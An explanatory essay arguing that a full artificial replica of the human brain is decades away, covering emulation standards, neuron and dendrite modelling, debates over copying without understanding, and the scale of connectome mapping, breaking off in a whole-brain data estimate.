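# Arguments that a full artificial replica of the human brain is more than a few decades away

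## What would count as a full replica, and the argument that none is near

A full replica of a human brain would be an artificial system that reproduces the internal workings of the whole organ, not only the behaviour it produces. Most proposals involve scanning a preserved brain in fine detail, then running a computer model of what the scan shows. Researchers call this whole brain emulation, and it is known in science fiction as mind uploading. Neuroscientists want a replica so they can run experiments and test drugs that they cannot try on living people. Others hope for a back-up copy of a person, or for artificial intelligence (AI) built on the human pattern. No replica of any mammal's brain exists, and many researchers expect to wait decades for a human one because of what a brain contains and how little of it anyone can yet measure.

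### What a brain is made of

A neuron is a cell that passes on electrical signals. Its branches, the dendrites, collect input from other cells. When the input crosses a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a pulse called a spike, which lasts about a millisecond, down a long fibre called the axon. At the far end, the spike reaches synapses, the contact points with other neurons. At most synapses, which are chemical, the spike releases a transmitter substance that crosses a gap a few dozen nanometres wide and makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire.

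Synapses vary in strength, and their strength changes with use. Neuroscientists call such lasting change plasticity and regard it as the basis of learning. A synapse thus stores information where it transmits signals. A recent map of part of a mouse's brain suggests that the well-known rule "neurons that fire together wire together" holds to varying degrees, according to Scientific American's *Biggest Brain Map Ever Shows Mouse Neurons in Stunning Detail*. Most of what biologists know about synapses comes from cell cultures and animals; knowledge of how they work in the human brain remains limited, according to the review *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex*.

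Neuromodulators and glial cells would further complicate a full replica. Neuromodulators are chemicals, including dopamine and many small proteins, that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Glial cells feed and insulate neurons and clear away used transmitter. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives an average of 86 billion neurons and 84 billion other cells, most of them glia.

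The widely cited figure of 86 billion neurons is uncertain because it comes from the brains of only four men. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) calculated that, with so small a sample, the true average could be anywhere between 73 and 99 billion, and that a count of five women's brains by the same method points to between 61 and 73 billion. Roberto Lent, whose laboratory counted the neurons in the women's brains, still defended the usual number in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). The dispute makes little difference to the task of copying a brain, which is enormous at either end of the range.

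Synapses are even harder to count. The estimates collected in *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) include 100 trillion for the whole brain and 150 trillion for the neocortex (the folded outer sheet) alone. A single neuron may have 1,000 to 30,000 synapses. All of this fits into about 1,200 cubic centimetres, although the review *Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology and Diseases* gives an average closer to 1,350.

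### Simulation and emulation

A system can produce outputs like a brain's without sharing any of its workings. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, therefore distinguishes a simulation, which matches outward results, from an emulation, which matches the internal chain of causes that produces them. An emulation does this at a chosen level of detail, such as whole neurons or single molecules.

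The roadmap also gives a stricter definition in symbols. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t and I the input it receives. The brain moves to its next state by some rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its state yields an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state X, rule F and output function G. The model simulates the brain if it starts from a matching state and gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within a tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is the same rule as f once each state of the model is paired with a state of the brain.

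This definition is hard to apply to real brains because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, with tiny differences at the start growing until two runs diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a less strict test, in which the model's errors need only stay smaller than the noise already present in the brain. A good emulation by that test would stay within the range of what the person might have done, but it would not have to make the same remark at the same moment as the original.

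*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough recent survey of the field, illustrates the distinction between imitating a person and emulating their brain with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can soon write in the diarist's style and express the diarist's opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory from the physical trace that stores it, or report that it has none.

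A diary contains too little information to identify the brain that wrote it, because many different brains could have written the same text. A million-word diary takes up about six megabytes. A 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, estimates that a human wiring map contains a few petabytes of structured information, which is hundreds of millions of times as much. Some of that information may not be specific to one person, since it could follow from the genome or from scans of other people. More text, or years of video, would improve the imitation, but it would still be fitted to the person's outputs and could go wrong in situations the record does not cover.

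### How much biology is enough

In practice, models fall along a scale between simulation and emulation, so someone has to define where emulation begins. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) set a minimum standard in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the survey's web edition. Schons, the project's leader, proposes a more demanding standard, called "biologically faithful" emulation, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. Comparing the two requires three terms. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a brain or region and the synapses between them. A point neuron is a simplified model neuron that has no shape and fires when the sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. A multi-compartment neuron is a model neuron with a shape, divided into pieces that can each be in a different electrical state.

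| Feature | Minimum for an emulation | Biologically faithful emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Nearly all neurons | Whole brain, in a virtual body |
| Wiring | Accurate connectome, down to synapses | Verified connectome of all neurons |
| Neuron model | Point neurons or better | Multi-compartment neurons |
| Cell types | Diverse | Diverse, including cells other than neurons |
| Timing | Fast enough to follow spikes | Milliseconds |
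| Plasticity | No requirement | Full growth and pruning of connections |
| Neuromodulators | No requirement | Interacting systems with feedback |

In the web edition, "nearly all" means 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume, while in the longer text it means 90% of neurons. This difference matters far less than the rows on plasticity and neuromodulators, because a model could meet the minimum and still be unable to learn. It might respond to a question but keep no lasting memory of it. Few people would call that a full replica of a human brain, and the faithful standard is closer to the ordinary meaning of the phrase. An announcement that someone has "emulated" a brain may therefore describe much less than readers assume.

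Meeting the minimum also does not establish how accurate a model is. Zanichelli and colleagues treat accuracy as a separate quantity, measured by comparing the model's predictions with a living brain. Researchers have not settled how accurate a model must be. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student who works on brain mapping at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that some researchers think recordings of brain activity would be enough to build a model, while others insist on biophysical accuracy.

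### Anyone's brain, one person's brain, and AI

A replica could be generic or individual. A generic replica would be a working human-type brain built from data on many people. It would sleep, wake, perceive and learn as humans do, but would hold no particular person's memories. An individual replica would keep one person's memories and character. Sandberg and Bostrom treat these as different levels of success. A generic replica must show the full range of human behaviour and learning capacity. An individual replica must resemble the original brain more than any other brain, and they suggest that people who knew an animal should be able to recognise its replica. They rank consciousness and survival of the self as higher levels, but largely leave both aside as too poorly understood to test.

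A generic replica may be harder to build than it seems, even though its builders could pool data and would not need every detail of a single brain. They would probably still need at least one complete human wiring map, or a very good substitute, because wiring that a computer draws at random from statistical rules falls short of even the minimum in the table, which includes an accurate connectome. They would also need the same knowledge of how neurons behave and change.

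AI that equals human abilities is also different from a full replica of the brain. Language models already surpass people at many cognitive tasks, as Schons points out, with an architecture that has little in common with brain tissue. The summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) compares AI to a glass crystal that sparkles like a diamond, and brain emulation to a diamond grown in a laboratory. Engineers could build human-level AI while still being far from a replica, so a forecast of human-level AI is not a forecast of a replica. Powerful AI might then help to build one, however.

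### The argument in four premises

In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle whose scientist Anton Arkhipov co-wrote the 2025 survey, described human brain emulation as "likely a few decades away". That could mean 2050 or 2080, so a cut-off at about 2060 makes the sceptical claim specific enough to be proved wrong.

1. A full replica needs three things: the wiring, the parameters (the numbers a model needs besides the wiring, such as synapse strengths and firing thresholds) and the update rules, by which a neuron's synapses and properties change with its activity and chemistry.
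2. None of these is available for the whole brain of any mammal.
3. Obtaining them requires slow physical work, and also knowledge that nobody yet has.
4. No shortcut will remove these needs in time.

Therefore nobody will build a full replica of a human brain before about 2060.

Some people who want the project to succeed support Premise 1. Sandberg and Bostrom argued that one could copy the brain without understanding it as a whole, provided one had a database of its parts and the local rules that carry it from one moment to the next. Their claim is hopeful, but it also lists what a copy would require. The LessWrong memo argues more bluntly that a scan and a working model of how neurons behave are each useless without the other, however perfect either is. The premise would fail if a computer could learn everything relevant from recordings of activity alone, as some of the researchers Brown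 mentions believe. That remains a hope, at least for a whole brain, because nobody has recorded every neuron of any animal's brain at once.

Few people dispute the facts behind premise 2. Complete connectomes exist for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, and for the fruit fly, which has about 140,000. The mouse has some 70 million, and the largest dense reconstruction of its brain covers one cubic millimetre. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at 0.00007% of the brain. It contains roughly 16,000 neurons, and people have fully checked the computer's tracing of only 104 of them. Less is known about parameters than about wiring, because the microscope images behind these maps show the shapes of cells but very little of the chemistry that sets how strongly a synapse acts.

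Premise 3 combines two obstacles: the labour of mapping a brain and ignorance of its update rules. To map a brain, technicians must fix the tissue chemically, slice or swell it, stain it and photograph it. Mapping the fly's brain took hundreds of scientists and a worldwide community of volunteers and other helpers six years, according to the McGovern Institute, and researchers there expect the mouse to take another 10 to 15. More money and more microscopes would speed up the mapping, but money would help less predictably with learning the update rules. Ideally, researchers would watch particular synapses change over hours and days in an intact brain, but the methods that resolve every synapse work only on dead tissue, so each brain yields a single still picture. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* treats these rules as the critical uncertainty and leaves open how many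 measurements it would take to determine them.

Most of the disagreement is over premise 4. It is a prediction about technologies that do not exist yet, so present-day measurements can support it only indirectly. A shortcut could take several forms. Software might trace neurons without human checking. Researchers might learn to read a synapse's behaviour from its structure and molecules, or might discover that most of the biological detail makes no difference. Premise 4 is a strong claim because it requires the remaining work to last until after 2060 even if such advances happen.

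### Three different conclusions

People who say that no replica is coming may mean any of three things, and the premises do not support them equally.

The most modest claim is that nobody will build a full replica by 2060 at the present pace. This claim rests almost entirely on premises 1 to 3. "Present pace" includes present effort, which is small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. The claim would no longer apply if someone started a crash programme with the budget of a large AI company.

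The bolder claim, that nobody will build one by then even with the help of very capable AI, needs premise 4 at full strength. The LessWrong memo accepts the modest claim but rejects this one. Its author thinks a human emulation is very unlikely before AI reaches general human ability, but supposes that superintelligent AI could then remove every obstacle except the physical ones, which would take about six months to overcome if everything went right, and more realistically over a year. These are rough estimates made with an AI model's help, and the one for learning the update rules is especially uncertain. Still, they show that one can consistently believe both that a replica is decades away on current trends and that it could arrive soon after a breakthrough in AI.

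Some critics go further and hold that a replica is impossible in principle, at any date. None of the four premises leads to that conclusion, which would need a different kind of reason, such as that no computer can compute what a brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom list several assumptions of their own that could turn out false, including that there is a level of detail below which the smaller parts stop mattering. If there is no such level, they concede, whole brain emulation is infeasible. Many sceptics about the timetable don't claim that a replica is impossible. Alan Jasanoff, a neuroscientist at MIT, said "never say never!" to the McGovern Institute about moving a mind to a machine, though he found it hard to imagine how anyone could do it on current knowledge.

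## Whether a brain can be copied before it is understood

Many people who doubt that a replica is near argue that nobody can copy the brain because nobody understands it. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a well-known version of this argument in 2011, in reply to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected technical progress to keep accelerating. They wrote that brain science has a "complexity brake". Closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons, they say in a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), so the brain gets harder to understand as researchers learn more. They also compared the brain to a bird, in lines quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*. They argue that someone with a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy still could not simulate its flight without knowing how everything in the bird works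 together.

The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman says in IEEE Spectrum's *The Consciousness Conundrum* that enthusiasts vastly underestimate the brain's complexity. He adds that a brain that receives exactly the same input twice never produces the same set of signals. This second point does little to weaken the case for copying, because a replica only has to match the brain to within the brain's own variation.

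Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, answered that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. Sandberg and Bostrom had already made that case in 2008, when they proposed copying the brain from its parts and local rules. They distinguish why a piece of cortex is organised as it is from how it is organised and how it responds to signals. Someone could describe the organisation and responses completely without knowing how the tissue produces intelligence. For example, if the brain binds the features of an object together through synchronised waves of firing, and those waves arise from the properties of single neurons and their connections, a correct model of the neurons will produce the waves even if its builders do not know what they are for.

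### Three kinds of understanding

"Understanding the brain" can mean at least three things. Knowledge of the parts is knowing how a neuron or synapse responds to its inputs and changes over time. Knowledge of relevance is knowing which parts and properties affect the result, and which a copier can leave out. Knowledge of function is knowing how the whole brain produces perception, memory and thought.

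Sandberg and Bostrom's reply removes the need for most knowledge of how the brain functions, but not all of it. They concede that builders need theories to recognise which data are relevant, and some understanding of higher-level phenomena to test whether a model works. They also assume that scientists can understand the brain's components at the chosen level of detail well enough to simulate them accurately.

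The bird comparison is somewhat weaker once these meanings are separated. An anatomical diagram leaves out knowledge of the parts, such as how a muscle contracts or how a feather bends in moving air. A programmer who had that knowledge, along with the physics of air, could calculate the bird's motion without a theory of flight. Allen and Greaves are right that the diagram is not enough, but it doesn't follow that someone making a copy must first understand how everything works together.

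### A chip that people copied from photographs

An experiment on a computer chip shows that copying a system can be very different from understanding it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor of early home computers such as the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A group called Visual6502 had removed the casing from a nearly identical chip, photographed the silicon through a light microscope and traced its 3,510 transistors and all their connections, partly with software and partly by hand. The group's simulator computes the voltage on every wire accurately enough to run the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

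Jonas and Kording then applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the simulated chip, as if it were an animal. They removed transistors one at a time to see which games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and some removals stopped only one game. The transistors that affected only one game do general jobs, such as adding numbers, that one game needs and another does not, but a careless researcher might conclude that the chip has transistors specific to Donkey Kong. An algorithm that sorted the transistors by their connections found several types, although the chip has only one physical type. None of these analyses led to the account of the processor that electrical engineering students learn, in which transistors form logic gates, gates form adders and registers, and these carry out instructions.

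The study weakens the hope that large amounts of data will explain the brain, but it is more encouraging about copying one. Jonas and Kording could not have done their experiments without a copy of the chip, and that copy worked perfectly. It worked because engineers already understood the parts completely: a transistor has three terminals and always gives the same output for the same input. Neurons behave partly at random, are far more complex, and come in hundreds of types in the human brain. The makers of Visual6502 also knew which details mattered, because the chip was designed so that only the transistors and wires affect its logic. And they could check the copy by running Donkey Kong, since people knew what the game should look like. Brain tissue offers none of these advantages, so the study shows that copying without knowledge of function is possible, but not how hard it would be for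 a brain.

According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen denied that human-level AI would arrive by 2045 and named three ways to get the software for it: a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent built from scratch. Engineers have since greatly improved AI by building it from scratch, with little help from neuroscience, so slow progress in understanding the brain did not hold AI back as he expected. For duplicating a brain, the complexity brake matters only if closer study keeps revealing new parts that a copy needs. Biologists certainly keep finding new parts, but whether a copy needs them depends on how much detail it must reproduce.

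### How far down a copy must go

Sandberg and Bostrom rank possible models in eleven levels, adapted from a list John Fiala introduced at a workshop in Oxford in 2007. From level 4 to level 10, each level keeps the contents of the previous one and adds finer detail. Level 5, for example, adds ion channels, which are pores in a cell's membrane that produce its electrical signals by letting charged atoms through.

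| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Information processing in the abstract, as in early AI |
| 2 | Brain regions and the links between them |
| 3 | Groups of neurons and their average activity |
| 4 | Single neurons, their spikes and the state of their synapses |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages in pieces of each neuron |
| 6 | Concentrations of transmitters and products of metabolism |
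| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and how active each gene is |
| 8 | How proteins join into complexes |
| 9 | Where those complexes lie inside the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules and their random behaviour |
| 11 | Quantum interactions |

Point neurons, the minimum for an emulation in the 2025 survey, belong at level 4, and neurons made of many compartments belong at level 5. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants placed the necessary level from 4 to 6. Two hoped that a more abstract model would be enough, and two thought that the first emulations might need elements of level 8 or 9. These were the untested opinions of a small group with an interest in the project.

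Someone copying a brain can make up for not knowing how neurons work by moving down the ladder towards a model of individual molecules, whose basic mechanics are well understood. But the computing power required rises rapidly with each step down and may be unattainable at level 11. The amount of data required rises too, and nobody has a method for recording the position of every molecule in a brain. In practice, therefore, the copier has to leave out most of the detail, which requires knowing what can safely be omitted.

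Sandberg and Bostrom assume that a brain simulation can leave out detail below some level between atoms and the whole brain, because the behaviour of larger parts no longer depends on exactly what the smaller parts are doing. They call this scale separation. Lasers and computers both have this property. Physicists can predict how a laser beam builds up without following each atom, and engineers can reproduce a computer's logic without modelling the currents in its circuits. Turbulent fluids lack it, so nobody can predict their large-scale motion exactly without also simulating the small-scale motion.

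The assumption can be stated more exactly using the roadmap's definition of emulation, in which f is the rule that updates the brain's full state x under an input I. Let c(x) be a coarse description of that state, such as which neurons are firing and how strong each synapse is. The finer detail can safely be ignored if some rule h satisfies c(f(I, x)) ≈ h(I, c(x)) for every state that a brain actually enters. Two brains with the same coarse description and the same input would then stay alike at that level, whatever their molecules were doing. If their coarse descriptions diverged by more than the usual noise, the description would be missing a detail that matters.

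Experimenters can change an animal's decision about what it senses by stimulating a single neuron, which counts against any model that represents only the average activity of groups of neurons. The right level of detail may also depend on how long the replica has to run. Sandberg and Bostrom think that a replica meant to work for only a few days could omit the growth of new neurons, which takes more than a week. To test the intermediate levels, they propose emulating a small piece of nervous system at several levels of detail and comparing each version with the living tissue. If a version matched, the detail it left out would be unnecessary in that piece, although other parts of the brain might still need it.

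### What dendrites do

Real dendrites do more than add up inputs the way a point neuron does. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) measured this added complexity using a detailed computer model of a rat pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex. They fed the model random patterns of incoming spikes, then trained artificial neural networks, which are built from layers of simple units, to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. They used the number of layers needed as a measure of the cell's complexity.

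A single unit was enough to imitate a point neuron, but the pyramidal cell required seven layers of 128 units each. This network accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage. Given one moment with a spike and one without, it rated the moment with the spike as more likely to contain one about 99% of the time. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers. ELSC, the Hebrew University's brain research centre, translates the result into roughly 600 to 900 point neurons for one cortical cell in its *In the Spotlight*.

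Most of this complexity came from the NMDA receptor, a molecule at synapses. It passes more current when the membrane around it is already active, so neighbouring synapses that receive input together can strengthen each other's effect. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the model cell, a network with a single hidden layer could reproduce the cell's output.

Beniaguev and colleagues call their figure of seven layers an upper bound, because a smaller network that their training never found might do as well. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that their network performs close to its best with only four layers. Some of the complexity also comes from the strict task of predicting each spike. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel needed only two layers in 2003 to predict a pyramidal neuron's output, but studies of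 that period tried to predict the average firing rate rather than each spike.

The strongest reply was *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023), by Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, who suspected that the earlier network was large because its design suited the problem badly. Their model has a set of internal memories that fade at different speeds, and a small network that combines new input with the current contents of those memories. It predicted the same cell's spikes equally well with about 53,000 adjustable numbers, compared with about 10 million for the earlier network. A variant that first adds up neighbouring synapses, as a stretch of dendrite might, needed only about 8,000. The cell was still complex, since accurate prediction took between 10 and 20 internal memories, many more than simplified neuron models usually have, and performance fell sharply when Spieler and colleagues removed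 the step that combines inputs non-additively.

This is encouraging about how much detail a copy of the brain would need. It suggests that a fairly compact summary can stand in for all the ion channels of a pyramidal cell, as would be expected if there is scale separation at the level of the neuron. It is less encouraging about how well the parts can be known, because both studies reproduced a computer model of a neuron. Biologists had already worked out that cell's channels, and the researchers could generate as much training data from the model as they liked. Nobody can stimulate all of a living neuron's synapses in that way. ELSC also leaves open how much of the cell's computing capacity the brain uses.

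Human neurons may be harder to represent with simplified models than rat neurons. The review *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that a model human neuron from the upper cortex can produce about 25 independent local NMDA-receptor spikes in its dendrites, compared with 14 in the equivalent rat model. Some human dendrites also respond to either of two inputs but not to both at once, a calculation that a neuron modelled as a single point cannot perform.

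The complexity of the neuron also affects how much the wiring matters. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) uses networks of the artificial neurons that Spieler and colleagues designed, which let researchers change each neuron's complexity without changing the connections. It finds that the benefit of wiring each neuron to a matching patch of the sensory input depends on how complex the neurons are. If this result carries over from artificial networks to brains, a modeller who chooses too simple a neuron may also misjudge which features of the wiring are important.

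Modellers have no agreed rule for how much of a neuron's shape to keep. They often begin with thousands of compartments per cell and merge them to save computing time. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, point out that the error grows gradually as the number of compartments falls, so there is no clear point at which to stop merging. The acceptable number depends on which inputs are used in the test.

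### Glial cells, gap junctions and neuromodulators

A wiring map shows dendrites, which are part of the neuron, but an emulation might also need things that the map shows only partly or not at all. Glial cells, for example, pass waves of calcium to one another and can excite or inhibit nearby neurons by releasing transmitter. Sandberg and Bostrom rated it only "possible" that an emulation would need them. Modeling glial cells in the same detail as neurons would take at least ten times as much storage, but their calcium signals take seconds or more, so the model could update them much less often than the neurons.

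Gap junctions are channels that join two cells directly and let current flow between them without a transmitter. They appear to be fairly rare in mammals, though they occur in the retina and in parts of the brainstem. The two membranes at a gap junction are about 2 nanometres apart, which is less than the 5-nanometre resolution that the Oxford workshop considered sufficient for scanning. A scan good enough for ordinary synapses might therefore miss some gap junctions.

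Neuromodulators are the most serious of the three. In 2008 scientists knew of about 10 major transmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, and Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation would very likely also need those not yet discovered. Many of these chemicals spread beyond the synapse that releases them. In simulations, a cell could detect a single release of dopamine from up to 20 micrometres away, a range that includes a great many other synapses. So two neurons can influence each other even if the map shows no connection between them.

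The roadmap contains a partial answer to the complexity brake on this point, since it suggests that the list of receptors and transmitters to identify is long but finite. Most neuromodulators act through a family of receptors that biologists can count in the genome. In 2003, some 150 to 200 of these receptors still had no known chemical that binds to them. At the rate of discovery at the time, researchers would match them all within about 20 years and find around 50 more transmitters. Sandberg and Bostrom expected more trouble with the next step, quantifying how each chemical affects each kind of cell.

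That step has gone slowly. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still treat which biological details an emulation needs as a central, unresolved question, and they list gap junctions, particular proteins, glial cells and neuromodulators among the doubtful cases. Of the hundreds of known signalling chemicals, only a small fraction have sensors that can show them at work in a living brain, and most brain models leave neuromodulation out. Modellers often omit these features for lack of data, so their absence from today's models is poor evidence that they are unimportant.

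Linssen and Koene use genetics to argue that small omissions could also add up. Studies of more than 200,000 people have linked hundreds of places in the genome to intelligence test scores, each with a tiny effect. One common gene variant changes how fast an enzyme breaks down dopamine at the front of the brain, which affects working memory. A replica that ignored many such differences might run without any obvious fault but think less well than the person it was copied from.

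### Finding errors in a copy that nobody understands

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain's algorithms work, thinks that copying a brain without understanding it would fail. The plan he criticises is to measure how each neuron turns inputs into outputs, map how the neurons connect, and run the resulting model. He argues that the first attempt will almost certainly behave wrongly and that its builders will not know why. They will have left out thousands of biological details, any of which might be the cause. Without knowing what a given circuit is supposed to do, they cannot tell which omission matters or whether a repair has worked.

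His best example is breastfeeding. While an infant suckles, certain neurons in the mother's hypothalamus fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin, which makes the milk flow. Researchers took decades to reproduce this behaviour from the properties of the individual neurons, although it can be described in one sentence, the cells are unusually easy to study, and everyone knew what the model had to do. The model that finally worked in 2008 had to include two chemicals that the cells release from their dendrites, which textbooks describe as the receiving end of a neuron.

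A reasonable set of measurements can also miss important processes. An animal that feels sick a few hours after tasting a new food learns to avoid it, but not if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. One proposed mechanism involves two chemical changes in the neurons that begin 15 to 30 minutes after the taste, one lasting about three hours and the other about eight. A laboratory that recorded how these neurons respond to the previous few seconds of input would get results that made no sense. Many receptors for neuromodulators cause similar problems, because they set off chains of reactions inside the cell that can change almost anything about it, over almost any length of time.

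Byrnes also questions whether copying the brain part by part would save work. He suspects that the brain has about as many kinds of component as kinds of functional circuit, rather than a few standard components in a vast number of arrangements. Working out what the circuits do might then take no more work than characterising every component. He puts the number of kinds of circuit at a few thousand at most, because the genome has only about 20,000 protein-coding genes to specify the brain and the rest of the body. The gene count sets only a loose limit, however, because genes act in combination and a single gene can produce several proteins.

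Some who replied to Byrnes would avoid the biology altogether. One commenter proposed raising mice in an enclosure full of cameras and sensors, then training a large artificial network to control a virtual mouse until it behaved exactly like a real one. A second network would learn to predict the first network's settings from brain scans. This would need little neuroscience, and errors would show up as differences in behaviour that further training could reduce. Other commenters objected that identical behaviour does not guarantee the same internal processes. Without the scans, the result would be a simulation, like the language model trained on a diary. The scans might make it a closer copy, but someone would first have to show that a network can learn how scans relate to behaviour.

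Another commenter preferred to simulate the brain in finer detail. If a computer could follow every molecule in a scanned brain, there would be little doubt that the copy was accurate, and its builders would need to understand only the parts. This answers Byrnes in principle, but in practice the lack of computing power and measurements would be a much larger obstacle than the lack of understanding it avoids.

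A less ambitious answer is to look for errors in small pieces before putting them together. Sandberg and Bostrom recommend checking each stage of the work on systems where the right answer is known, and Linssen and Koene propose tests that would cover both a model's spike patterns and the skills of the person it represents. Byrnes's own example gives this approach some support. The researchers who modelled the oxytocin neurons found the missing mechanisms by trying to match a recorded pattern of bursts. They had to know what the circuit does, but they did not need a theory of the whole brain. Repairing a replica would probably take the same kind of understanding for a great many circuits. That is more than the simplest version of the copying plan allows for, but much less than the complete understanding that Allen and Greaves had in mind.

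Nobody can record the human brain neuron by neuron to obtain the patterns that a model should match. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want to start with the roundworm, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly. They would collect wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual animals and find out by experiment which details a good model needs. This work could settle many general questions about which details matter, but not all of them for people if human dendrites differ from a rat's as much as the models suggest.

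Byrnes is pessimistic about copying a brain without understanding it, but he thinks people on both sides of the argument should want a complete wiring map of a human brain. Both routes begin with this map, and he expects producing it to be the hard, slow and expensive part.

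## Mapping the wiring of a whole human brain

Researchers know how to map human brain tissue synapse by synapse, but the largest piece they have mapped is the cubic millimetre mentioned earlier. A whole brain has about 1.2 million times that volume, and most of the difficulty comes from this difference in scale.

### From a piece of cortex to a map

The cubic millimetre came from the temporal lobe of a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy, whose surgeons removed it to reach diseased tissue underneath. Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues describe how they mapped it in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (2024). They put the fresh tissue straight into a chemical fixative to preserve its structure, stained it with heavy metals to make the cell membranes visible, and set it in resin.

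A whole brain would be harder to preserve this well, because it would presumably have to come from someone who had just died and because fixative soaks into tissue slowly. Researchers can still identify synapses in tissue preserved soon after death, but this tissue sometimes contains empty membranes that fresh samples do not.

A machine then cut the block into 5,019 slices, each about 34 nanometres thick, and collected them on a tape. A whole brain would make nearly 6 billion slices of the same size. They have to be this thin because the finest axons are only about 50 nanometres wide. An axon that runs straight through the stack crosses some 30,000 slices per millimetre, and some axons reach from the top of the brain to the lower spinal cord. One torn or missing slice can therefore interrupt many neurons. Technicians would first have to divide a large brain into slabs about a millimetre thick,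 and Zanichelli and colleagues note that clean cuts get harder as the brain gets bigger.

The team's electron microscope scanned each slice with 61 beams at once, at 4 nanometres per pixel. A single slice could produce 350 gigabytes of images. Slices stretch and shift, so software had to compare neighbouring images and warp them back into line. The aligned images take up 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 million gigabytes.

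Other software traces each neuron from slice to slice by starting at a point inside a cell and filling outwards until it reaches the membrane, much as a paint program fills a shape with colour. This produces short fragments that are nearly always correct. Of 365,404 that people later checked, only 13 contained parts of two different cells. Most errors arise in the next step, when the software joins the fragments. A loose setting merges neurons that should be separate, while a strict one leaves single neurons in pieces. With the looser of two settings that Shapson-Coe and colleagues tried, the average neuron needed 400 corrections for false joins and 238 for breaks. With the stricter setting, it needed 257 for false joins and 504 for breaks.

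A separate program for detecting synapses missed about 11% of the excitatory ones, which make the next neuron more likely to fire, and 35% of the inhibitory ones, which make it less likely to. A replica built directly from this output would lack about a third of the synapses that restrain firing. The reported total for the same piece of tissue has also varied, from 130 million synapses in the first release in 2021 to 150 million in the 2024 paper and 183 million on the project's website.

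The map shows why a builder could not draw the connections at random from average figures. An axon that contacts another neuron makes just one synapse about 96% of the time, but a few pairs of neurons are connected far more strongly, including one pair that shared 53 synapses. Shapson-Coe and colleagues simulated axons with their real paths and numbers of synapses, but assigned their partners at random from the dendrites within reach. The simulation produced far fewer strong connections than the tissue contained. Better statistical rules might reproduce how common these connections are, but a builder would still need a map to know which neurons they join.

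### Checking the software's work

Expert reviewers spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Google's *A Browsable Petascale Reconstruction of the Human Cortex* (2021), which announced the first release of the data, reported 104 proofread cells. The published total has hardly changed since. The sample's website, run by Harvard and Google, lists 100 proofread cells, and their *Released datasets and visualizations in Neuroglancer* lists the original 104. The true number is probably higher, because anyone can apply to proofread online and these corrections go into a shared version of the map.

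One person working full time would need about 28 years to proofread the sample's roughly 16,000 neurons at 3.5 hours each. Millions of fragments would still be unchecked, many of them from axons that pass through the sample between cells outside it. Shapson-Coe and colleagues consider proofreading the whole volume infeasible for a single laboratory.

At the same rate, manually checking 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or about 150 million working years. This estimate is probably too low for the large cells of the cortex, whose axons extend far beyond a cubic millimetre. Checking only the nearby part of one such axon in a mouse takes about 40 hours. The estimate may be too high for the cerebellum, where most neurons must be small because 69 billion of them fit into a tenth of the brain's volume. Either way, nobody could map a human brain with this much manual checking.

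### Scaling up to a whole brain

A voxel is the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel. To see synapses properly, researchers usually ask for voxels 10 to 20 nanometres across. At 10 nanometres, 100,000 voxels fit along a millimetre and 10^15 fit into a cubic millimetre. For a brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres, the sums are as follows:

- **Voxels:** 1.2 × 10^6 × 10^15 = 1.2 × 10^21.
- **Data:** at two bytes per voxel, 2.4 × 10^21 bytes, or 2.4 zettabytes.
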